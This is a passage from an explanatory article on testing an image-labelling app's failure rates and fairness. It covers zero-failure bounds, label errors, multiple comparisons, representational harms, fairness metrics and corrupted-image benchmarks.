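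The upper bound is easy to misuse as a best guess. Suppose the company has tested one hazard on 3,000 photos and another on 30,000, with no failures in either. Ranking the hazards by their bounds would make the first look ten times worse, only because the company tested it less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as an estimate in order to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the test results with existing knowledge, such as the record of earlier versions. The estimate then depends on the starting assumption, or prior. For example, after 30,000 photos with no failures, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give expected failure rates of about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 60,000.

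Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between an unacceptable failure rate and a rate half as high. For the photo company, 30,000 clean photos are about 4.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in 10,000, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. They are only 1.0015 times as likely at 1 in 20 million as at 1 in 10 million, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the app makes five or ten errors a day. A single failure would be about twice as likely at the higher of those two rates, so it would be much stronger evidence than 30,000 clean photos.

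### Photos that are related or untypical

All these figures assume independent photos. Suppose the 30,000 photos show 3,000 people, ten times each. If the model misreads something about a person's face or hair, it may do so in all ten photos, in which case the company has in effect run only 3,000 tests. A standard correction divides the number of photos by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of photos per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 photos count as about 5,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,800. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count people instead of photos. A burst of near-identical shots should also count as one.

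*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the equivalent formulas for testing language models on related questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, correcting the standard errors can more than triple them. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so understating them threefold is equivalent to counting each independent image nine times.

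The calculation also fails if the mix of test photos differs from the mix users upload. Suppose 29,000 of the clean photos were taken in daylight and 1,000 in dim light, but 60% of users' photos are dim. The bound for dim photos is 3 in 1,000, so dim photos alone could cause failures in up to 1.8 of every 1,000 uploads, 18 times the bound from the pooled test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of re-weighting, with each class of situation weighted by its modelled frequency.

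Re-weighting helps only if the photos within each group resemble those in use. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that certain limits on the error rate for each class still hold when the classes become more or less common, provided that the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. If the company staged its dim photos in a studio and users take theirs in nightclubs, correct weights won't make the claim valid.

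### Wrong reference labels

A reference label is the answer that testers treat as correct. Wrong reference labels can create apparent failures, like the unnoticed dogs in the "no animal" photos, or hide real ones. Suppose a program that checks whether each accusing label fits its photo catches only 80% of the misfits. If it finds none in 30,000 photos, the bound is $3/(0.8 \times 30{,}000)$, or 1.25 in 10,000. The 80% is also an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a test that allows for this uncertainty and keeps the risk of certifying an unreliable model at a chosen level, such as 5%. Good models are less likely to pass this test if the checking program is inaccurate.

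Even a test set that researchers have trusted for years can have many wrong labels. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photos, each with one label from a list of 1,000. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels and showed each photo to five paid online workers. Fewer than three workers agreed with the original label for 2,916 photos, or 5.8% of the set. This is a minimum error rate, because nobody checked the photos that the algorithm hadn't flagged. Across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

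*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined a leading model's mistakes on a part of ImageNet for which experts had already listed several acceptable labels per photo. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent errors and threw out 298 because the model was right, the case was unclear or the reference label was at fault. This raised the model's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 errors were "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the labels. Dismissing all 676 as label noise would have hidden these roughly 150 major errors.

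The same team found 797 validation photos that were exact copies of training photos, and every one had a different label in the two sets. Both labels were often defensible. Of the 331 training labels the team could check, 219 described the photo acceptably.

Those models are now old, but the labels are still a problem. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, found that 33.3% of the photos deserved more than one label, and found no object from the list in 3.8%. Earlier projects estimated that 11% to 21.6% of the photos had several labels. Part of the difference comes from how closely annotators look. The team first asked them to mark every object, then dropped the rule because it encouraged zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide.

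Correcting the labels doesn't help all models equally. GPT-5.4, a general model that accepts images, gained 5.1 percentage points, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that corrections almost halved the gap between the best models of these two kinds in an earlier stage of the work, which covered 625 of the 1,000 labels. A test set can therefore favour a model that has learned the habits of the people who labelled it. The new labels may also be biased, since annotators could see other models' suggestions while they worked.

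An error rate of 12% in the reference labels is 1,200 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The photo company's reviewers already check every apparent failure, but they also need to check a random sample of the passes to estimate how many are failures with wrong labels.

### Checking many slices, and checking repeatedly

Suppose the company compares 40 slices with the app's average and raises an alarm whenever a slice looks worse at the 5% significance level. Even if all the slices are equally good, it should expect two false alarms. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. An alarm then requires a slice to look worse at the 0.125% level, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

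The correction makes real problems in small slices harder to detect. For grave hazards, the company might use new photos to retest every slice that raised an alarm before the correction. If it retests two slices, it needs to correct the second test for two comparisons instead of 40.

A claim that every group is safe needs a correction too. For the ten countries with 3,000 clean photos each, a bound of 1 in 1,000 holds with 95% confidence for any one country. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 99.5% confidence. This changes the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3 and raises the bound to about 1 in 570.

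Searching for a good score threshold also involves multiple comparisons. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, tries 100 candidate thresholds and tests each at the 0.05% level. Simply picking the most permissive threshold that looks good enough on the data provides no guarantee.

Testing until the result is good enough causes a similar problem. Suppose the photo company plans to pass the model after 30,000 photos without a failure, but extends the test to 47,400 photos after one failure and to 63,000 after a second. Each bound is correct on its own, but a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit now has three chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is 9.4%, nearly twice the advertised 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives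 a bound that stays valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop.

Their bound covers a different quantity, the chance that the next test produces a kind of failure not yet seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 20,000 photos have revealed 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, the chance that the next photo reveals a new kind is about 4 in 20,000. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of coding agents, not image classifiers. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind. For example, an animal label on a child and one on a man in a hood might count as one kind or two.

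### Comparing two versions on the same images

To compare a new version of its model with the old one, the company should run both on the same photos and look at those where only one fails. Photos that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each remaining photo is like a coin toss, so with $b$ new failures and $c$ fixed ones, the difference $c-b$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

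In data from Vasudevan and colleagues, a second model corrected 209 of the first model's mistakes but made 170 mistakes where the first had been right. The difference of 39 has a standard deviation of about 19.5, so the improvement is borderline significant at the 5% level. Treating the two error counts as if they came from separate sets of photos would give a standard deviation of about 27, and the improvement would no longer look significant.

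The reference labels also biased the comparison against the second model, because the panel had reviewed all of the first model's mistakes but not the second model's new ones. When the panel examined 198 of the second model's answers that it had not seen before, it found that 92 were correct or had a faulty reference label. That left the second model with 249 errors, clearly fewer than the first model's 378. Testers therefore need to review both versions' failures equally carefully.

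Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a new version is as safe as the old one. Suppose the new version adds six accusing labels and removes four in 300,000 photos. The net increase of two could easily be due to chance, but its rough 95% upper bound is about seven, or 2.4 in 100,000. If the company decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 1 in 100,000, the new version has not met that requirement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance, and also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance produces.

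Comparing several versions of a classifier requires testing them on the same images, analyzing the results as pairs, and correcting for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues for pairing and correction in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, based on a test of six language models, which make 15 pairs. Many researchers don't even report error bars. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined 347 publications and found that unsubstantiated claims of superiority were common. Whatever the totals, someone should look at each new failure and judge its severity.

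### Ways round the sample-size limit

Testers can reach stronger conclusions from fewer images if they are willing to assume more. Importance sampling means testing some kinds of photo more often than they occur in use and then weighting the results to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if photo $i$ fails and 0 if it passes, $P$ is how common that kind of photo is in use, and $Q$ is how common it is in the test. Suppose dim party photos make up 1% of use, and the company believes that nearly all failures occur there, so it uses them for 27,000 of its 30,000 test photos. If all 27,000 pass, party photos can account for at most about 110 errors a day. But even if the other 3,000 photos all pass, ordinary photos could still account for up to 99,000. Focusing on party photos reduces the number of test photos needed only if ordinary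 photos almost never fail, which this test can't establish.

Testers can also choose the hardest cases they can find and argue that a model that passes them will pass easier ones. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which a search makes 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones. One clean run of that search provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the search also made 90% of safe models fail, a clean run would provide no evidence, so testers have to know how both kinds of model respond.

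Testers who hand-pick hard images have to be right about which images are hard. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photos on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. The model that got the most of these right, 24, had the lowest accuracy of the four on the wider test. Neither a score on hand-picked cases nor a count of what a red team finds gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

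Testers can also use the scores themselves, since a photo that just misses the threshold is more worrying than one that scores near zero. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 photos have a raw animal score above 2, 30 score above 3 and three score above 4. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each step, a threshold of 6 implies a failure rate of about 1 in a million, or 100 errors a day. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes a standard that uses more flexible curves from extreme value theory to extend score distributions beyond the tested range. These methods all assume that the pattern continues. A rare group of photos that the model confidently gets wrong could break that pattern without producing any near misses in the sample.

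Finally, the company can release the model in stages. If it starts with 1% of users, it will process a million photos a day and reach 30 million in a month. With no failures, the bound would be 1 in 10 million, provided that the early users resemble the rest, their photos are close to independent and somebody notices every failure. But if users report only one failure in 100, a month without reports supports a bound of 1 in 100,000. Failures during the test also harm the people in the photos. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the app would insult about 100 of them on the first day.

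## Testing the labels given to people

Testers have to decide which labels are harmful before they can count them, and this is difficult for photos of people. Some harmful labels are plainly wrong, like "gorilla" on a photo of two friends. Others are correct and do harm only through a pattern across thousands of photos, so a reviewer who looks at one photo at a time won't object to any of them.

### Four kinds of harm

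Much of the early research on unfair algorithms dealt with allocational harms, in which members of a group unfairly lose access to something such as a job, a loan or a home. A photo tagger is rarely used to make such decisions, but it can affect how people see a group and, as a result, the group's standing in society. Researchers call this representational harm, and Katzman and colleagues divide it into four types.

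Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect than others. A racial epithet does this on any photo, and "gorilla" did it in 2015 because racists have long likened Black people to apes. The tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes is a milder case. Stereotyping means repeating an over-general belief about a group, as when a tagger puts "nurse" on photos of female doctors. Erasing means failing to recognise a group's members or things closely tied to its identity. Leaving "person" off photos of people in hijabs erases Muslims, and a label vocabulary that has Christian objects but no "menorah" erases Judaism whatever photos people upload. Reifying means treating a group's boundaries as natural and fixed, as a classifier does when it sorts everyone into "man" or "woman" by appearance.

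A tagger can stereotype people even if every label is correct. Some taggers tend to give men labels about their professions and women labels about their looks, which implies that a man's job and a woman's appearance are what matter about them. Katzman and colleagues also describe how a system harms individuals when it assigns them a gender or a race, usually without asking, because it denies them the chance to identify themselves.

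### Five ways of measuring them

Katzman and colleagues sort earlier tests into five approaches. Here is how testers could use each one to look for stereotyping:

| Approach | What testers do | A test for stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Look for labels, images or pairings that they have already judged unacceptable | Check the vocabulary for "girly" and "boyish" |
| Distribution | Compare how often each group gets a label | See whether men get more profession labels than women |
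| Performance | Compare accuracy between groups | See whether "doctor" is more accurate on photos of men |
| Perturbation | Change one aspect of an image and see whether the labels change | Compare labels on similarly composed photos of male and female chief executives |
| Internals | Examine what the model computes on the way to a label | Draw a heat map to see whether a truck in the picture led the model to call a woman "man" |

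Testers can use any of these approaches to look for any of the four harms. For example, a performance test may find lower accuracy for one group. The gap suggests a stereotype if the label is "doctor" and the group is women. It is demeaning if the label is "human" and the group is Black people, and it is a form of erasure if the labels are everyday objects and the photos come from poorer countries. A system that appears to assign gender perfectly is a warning sign of reifying, because nobody can do that from appearance alone. Since the same method can test for different harms, Katzman and colleagues recommend that testers state which one they have in mind.

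Each approach also misses problems that another would find. Say the photo company tests its app on 1,000 photos of male doctors and 1,000 of female doctors. The app labels 900 in each group "doctor", so a comparison of accuracy on that label shows no difference. But the app also adds "nurse" to 300 of the women and 20 of the men, which a comparison of label frequencies would reveal. To find the cause, which neither comparison shows, the company could photograph the same people again in wigs and see whether long hair makes the app add the "nurse" label.

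Reducing one harm can make another worse. Removing the labels that name social groups is the obvious way to avoid reifying them, but it conflicts with the obvious way to avoid erasing them, which is to add such labels and apply them correctly. A tagger without group labels might describe a photo of a suffragist march as "people", "walking" and "street", leaving out the reason the women were marching. Filters can also erase groups, as when Tumblr's ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities. Even making label frequencies equal can hide real differences in people's experience, for example if Black and white football players are given the same mix of labels.

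The right compromise depends on what the product is for. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media platform might remove labels that could demean someone, while the developers of a tagger for blind users might decide that omissions are worse than an occasional wrong label. If the photo company blocked all animal labels on photos that contain people, it would prevent the most demeaning errors, but a blind user would no longer learn that her guide dog was in the picture. When the company changes its label vocabulary to reduce one harm, it should rerun the tests for the others.

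### Four tests from 2018 to 2022

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested the performance of commercial systems that classify faces by gender, comparing results across combinations of gender and skin tone. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), by Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, summarises this and a later audit as finding that such systems more often misgender darker-skinned women or fail to recognise them.

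Testing gender and skin tone separately can understate the error rate for people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose a classifier errs on 21% of darker-skinned women and 1% of each of the other three groups, and all four groups are the same size. The error rate is then 1% for men and 11% for women, and likewise 1% for lighter-skinned people and 11% for darker-skinned people. Both comparisons show a disparity, but 11% is only about half the error rate for darker-skinned women.

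OpenAI's test of its model CLIP used the incidence approach and then compared groups. CLIP scores an image against any phrases the user types in. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, had it choose a label for each of 10,000 images from FairFace, a public collection of face photos. Fourteen of the labels combined a race category with "man" or "woman". The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the photos, and the rates varied widely by FairFace's race categories:

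| Race category | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The last column, which adds the other two, shows how a single "harmful label" rate can hide differences between groups. CLIP's combined rates for Black and white people were almost identical, but it gave Black people non-human labels more than two and a half times as often as white people, and it gave white people crime-related labels more often than any other group. A test suite that rates dehumanising labels as more severe has to report them separately.

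Young people were also more likely to get non-human and crime-related labels, so the team added the label "child" and ran the test again. The share of 10- to 19-year-olds given either kind of label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The original labels for people named only men and women, so none fit a photo of a child well, and the classifier could choose a bad match. A customer who left "child" off the list would get the worse result, so a company that lets customers choose labels needs to test carelessly written lists too.

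Agarwal and colleagues also compared the labels CLIP gave to male and female members of the US Congress. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When the team lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The higher threshold had only hidden these associations, so users would see them if an engineer later lowered a product's threshold to improve recall. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, traces the model's social biases to the unfiltered internet images and text on which OpenAI trained it.

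In April 2020, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ran a small perturbation test on Google's image-labelling service. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the service gave the label "gun" to a photo of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar photo of a light-skinned person. It also gave the label "gun" to a photo of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer, but that label disappeared when someone covered the hand with a salmon-coloured overlay. Google apologised and adjusted its confidence scores, and within three days the photo no longer got the "gun" label. The company said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tested several images herself, thought the case might be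 an inaccuracy without a statistical bias.

The overlay test showed that changing the colour of a hand could change the label. It could not show how often this happens or whether skin tone was the cause, since a flat patch of colour also removes shadows and texture. The photo company could answer both questions with a larger test, photographing many people of different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and adding overlays of several colours to light and dark hands. If the two hands got different labels in six matched pairs, and the darker hand got the "gun" label in all six, the probability of all six pairs going the same way by chance would be 1 in 32.

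In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reported a later test in which darkening a cartoon character's skin was, in most cases, enough for Google's service to label the character an animal instead of a human. He gave no count, and results from drawings may not apply to photos.

Goyal and colleagues at Meta wanted tests that developers could repeat on any model. They counted animal names and one crime-related label, "prison", as harmful, and measured how often at least one of these appeared among a model's top five labels for a photo of a person. They treated "dog" as harmful on close-up faces but not automatically on wider photos, where a dog might be in the picture. The ranking of models depended on the photos. On the close-up faces, models that had learned without human labels did best. On the wider photos, models trained on Instagram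 images tended to give the most harmful labels, however they had learned.

For geographical differences, they used Dollar Street, a collection of photos from 289 households in 54 countries. A model scored a hit if one of its top five labels was correct. The hit rate was about 0.25 lower for low-income households than for high-income ones, and about 0.20 lower in Africa than in Europe. The team calculated a rate for each household before averaging, so that homes with many similar photos didn't count more than others. But income and region are closely linked in the collection. Of the 63 African households, 37 were in the lowest income group, compared with none of the 34 European ones. Income could therefore explain much of the gap between the continents.

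In its third test, the team looked up the images whose internal vectors were closest to that of a given face and counted how many showed someone of the same gender. This method needed no labels from the model and avoided training a gender classifier just to check for bias.

### FHIBE and the question of who assigns groups

All of these tests need photos of people whose group the testers know. Developers have often taken such photos from the web without asking anyone. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), which Sony AI published in *Nature*, describes an alternative called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. It has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

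Sony hired data suppliers, who recruited people to submit photos of themselves. Participants agreed that their photos could be used to test AI. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, which was typically 12 times the local minimum wage. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked each photo by hand. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and many details of their appearance. Other annotations describe the lighting, the weather, the camera and the outlines of faces, hair and clothing.

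Getting consent on these terms is expensive. Sony collected 28,703 photos for about $308,500 and kept just over a third. Fixed costs such as quality checks and legal advice added about $450,000, bringing the total to around $74 per published photo, excluding pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. At $10.75 a photo for collection alone, the photo company's suite of 300,000 photos would cost more than $3.2 million.

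Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP again on FHIBE, this time with labels describing gender. It gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It also often misgendered people whose hair didn't fit gender stereotypes. The team then asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, what people did for a living, and its answers included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief". When the team asked what crime a person had committed, a question with no valid answer, the model gave toxic replies more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he".

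FHIBE's detailed annotations can help testers explain a gap as well as find it. One face-detection model, RetinaFace, did worse on men partly because more of them were bald. In another test, models that find people in photos did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but better on lighter-skinned people in FACET, an older collection. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this conflict to differences in pose and in how much of the body was visible. One of the models showed no significant difference by skin tone in photos where most of the body was visible. If the team had used only one collection, it could have reported a skin-tone bias in either direction, depending on which one it chose.

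The collection also has gaps. Nearly half the photos come from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe. People tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, which probably makes the photos easier to classify than those in everyday use. When the team split participants by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had nine photos, far too few to establish a low error rate. FHIBE also includes nobody under 18, although young people were among those CLIP mislabelled most often in 2021, so the photo company would still need to find families willing to provide photos of children.

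CLIP and BLIP-2 are old models, and findings about them may not hold for newer ones. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested face matching in models that handle both images and text, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one of its two photo collections, five of the eight models that gave usable results had their highest error rate on white people. Many older face-matching systems did worst on darker-skinned groups. Differences between ethnic groups were larger in the second collection. Face matching is a different task from tagging, so these results don't show whether the models would give people demeaning labels. But they are a reason not to assume that a new model will fail the same groups as an old one.

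Test results can also depend on who assigns people to groups. FHIBE's participants described themselves. Casual Conversations, one of the collections used by Goyal and colleagues, combines self-reported gender with annotators' ratings of skin tone. In Open Images MIAP, another collection they used, annotators judged gender and age by appearance. Judging by appearance reifies groups in the way Katzman and colleagues describe, and the judgement may be wrong. Self-reports can be inconsistent, since two people with similar skin may choose different points on a scale. For skin tone, the company could collect both self-reports and ratings from several annotators, then check whether its conclusions depend on which it uses.

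Wrong group labels usually make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of lighter-skinned people and 3% of darker-skinned people, the groups are equal in size, and a rating tool assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 1.4% and 2.6%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. If the labeling mistakes aren't random, the gap can also look larger. For example, if a tool rates people as darker in dim light, errors caused by the lighting will look like errors caused by skin tone.

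The number of groups also matters. Goyal and colleagues merged the six types of the Fitzpatrick skin-tone scale into "lighter" and "darker", which could hide a problem that affects only people with the darkest skin. Skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps when they split people by both skin tone and ancestry than when they used only one.

### When measures of fairness disagree

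Once testers have an error rate $e_g$ for each group $g$, they need a way to compare them. The simplest measures are the difference between the highest and lowest rates and the ratio of the two. A third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$\Delta = \max_g e_g - \min_g e_g, \qquad R = \frac{\max_g e_g}{\min_g e_g}, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |e_i - e_j|}{2n^2\,\bar e}$$

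Here $n$ is the number of groups and $\bar e$ is their average error rate. If all groups have the same rate, $\Delta$ and $G$ are 0 and $R$ is 1. Suppose the photo company compares two versions of its app by how many accusing labels, such as "thief", each puts on 100,000 photos of people in each group:

| Version | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Difference | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
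| Old | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| New | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.3 |

The new version is fairer when measured by the difference, but less fair when measured by the ratio or the Gini coefficient. If the company relied on the ratio, it would keep the old version and falsely accuse both groups far more often. Only the new version meets the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 for every slice, so it is the only one the company can release. The ratio is still useful for deciding what to investigate next, because darker-skinned people get four of every five accusing labels that remain, and users may notice the pattern.

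Ratios also become unreliable when errors are rare. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* found that at strict thresholds, small differences produced ratios too large to interpret easily. If one group has no errors, the ratio is infinite or undefined. The choice of measure also affects how real systems compare. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compared five face-recognition classifiers across four races and two genders, and found that different measures of bias ranked them differently.

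The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) applies one threshold to everyone, following an ISO standard on differences between groups (2024). Some earlier studies gave each group the threshold that suited it best, which makes a system look fairer than it is. A photo app that doesn't know its users' skin tone couldn't choose thresholds this way. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison at a range of thresholds to see whether the conclusion changes.

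Fime, a testing company, and French academic partners including the University of Caen Normandy and the research agency CNRS examined how 19 fairness measures behave. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* explains the method behind Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*. Using four public collections of faces, the researchers made conditions worse in controlled steps by blurring or darkening images, removing people from some groups, or tightening the threshold. A good measure should change steadily as conditions get worse and give consistent conclusions across groups. No measure was the most reliable in every situation, and even variants within the ISO standard behaved differently under the same conditions.

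Sanon, who works for Fime, advises testers to choose a measure based on the cause of bias they expect. For example, measures of relative inequality may suit a system whose main risk comes from its threshold, while differences in error rates are steadier when groups vary in size. His article gives none of the figures behind this advice, and the study covers face matching, so the recommendations may not carry over to tagging. The photo company could still easily borrow the method by darkening its test photos in steps and dropping any measure that didn't rise as the errors became more unequal. This would show only that a measure responds to inequality, not whether a given gap in "thief" labels is acceptable.

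### A perfect score for a useless detector

A contest at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference used fairness scores to decide the winner. Teams built classifiers to detect AI-generated faces, and the organisers compared results across six groups based on two genders and three bands of skin tone. An automated tool had assigned the people in the images to these groups. *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, 2026) reports that the contest drew 158 participants from 20 countries. According to *Fairness or folly* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a press release about that paper, the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores by calling every image fake, which gave their detectors an accuracy of 50% and a false positive rate of 100%.

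The scoring used four measures. Demographic parity compares the share of images that a detector flags as fake in each group. Equalised odds, which the contest used in two forms, compares both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Overall accuracy equality compares the share of correct answers. A detector that calls every image fake has a flag rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of 100% in every group, so three of the four measures show no gap. Accuracy can still vary if the share of fake images differs between groups, which may be why the scores were only near-perfect.

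The organisers, Hu, Wang and colleagues, foresaw that a fair detector might perform poorly, so their proposal, *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, planned to rank only detectors that beat a baseline on a performance measure such as AUC. But AUC depends on the order of the scores, while the fairness measures used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Suppose a good detector gives each image a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a team replaces it with $0.5 + s/2$. The order and the AUC stay the same, but every image now scores at least 0.5 and counts as fake. The team would pass the performance check and get an almost perfect fairness score, even though the detector would be useless at that threshold.

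If the top-ranked entry was one of the two that labelled everything fake, its fairness score is no evidence that its techniques made it fairer. Hu credits the entry's fairness to carefully chosen training data, a combination of several networks and running the detector on altered copies of each image, but does warn of "trivial solutions under fixed thresholds".

The press release proposes that teams report several trade-offs between fairness and performance. These would form a Pareto frontier, the set of results that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Reporting the frontier would make the useless detector easy to spot, but might not exclude it. A detector with no gap between groups drops off the frontier only if another detector with no gap performs better. If every better-performing detector has even a tiny gap, the useless one stays on.

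A detector that gives every face the same label has no gap in error rates between groups, so a fairness test also has to set minimum performance for every group, at the same threshold it uses to measure the gap. For example, a detector might have to catch at least 90% of fake faces and wrongly flag at most 1% of real ones in each group, which rules out calling everything fake or everything real. The test should also compare each group's error rate with its rate under the previous version, because a developer could otherwise close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group it used to serve best.

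The photo company's suite has a similar weakness. An app that gave people no labels would pass every test for insulting and accusing labels, and would fail only the test that requires it to find at least 98% of people in every slice. An app that labelled everyone "person" and nothing else would pass every test. The company therefore also needs minimum recall for other labels that people use to search photos of each other, such as "wedding", "doctor" and "dog", measured separately for each group.

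## Testing on images unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the images in a model's training set and those it meets in use. Suppose the photo company trains its labeller mostly on sharp daylight pictures. Its users will also upload scanned prints, nightclub photos and pictures from phones that don't exist yet. Testers get hold of such images in different ways, depending on the kind of shift:

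| Kind of shift | Example from the photo app | How testers get the images |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | A blurred, very dark photo of a child | Damage copies of ordinary test photos with software |
| New place or camera | Weddings in a country missing from the training set | Collect photos from the new source |
| Unusual pose or setting | A man lying under a car, seen from his feet | Stage photos or edit existing ones |
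| Object outside the label vocabulary | A pangolin, when the app has no label for one | Collect photos of things the vocabulary omits |

Testers can count right and wrong labels on blurred photos, because a child in a blurred photo should still be labeled a person. A photo of a pangolin has no correct label if the classifier has no category for pangolins, so testers check whether it returns no label.

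### Damaged copies and corruption error

Degraded images are the easiest to test, because an engineer can darken a labelled photo without relabelling it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, artificial snow and fog, and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation photos, each at five strengths. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked developers not to train on it, because it is meant to test how well a model handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

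Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different kinds of damage aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under damage $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error and its mean are:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

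Here is a small invented example with only two kinds of damage:

| Error rate (%) | Undamaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, noise | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New model, noise | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 210 |
| AlexNet, fog | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 300 |
| New model, fog | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 150 |

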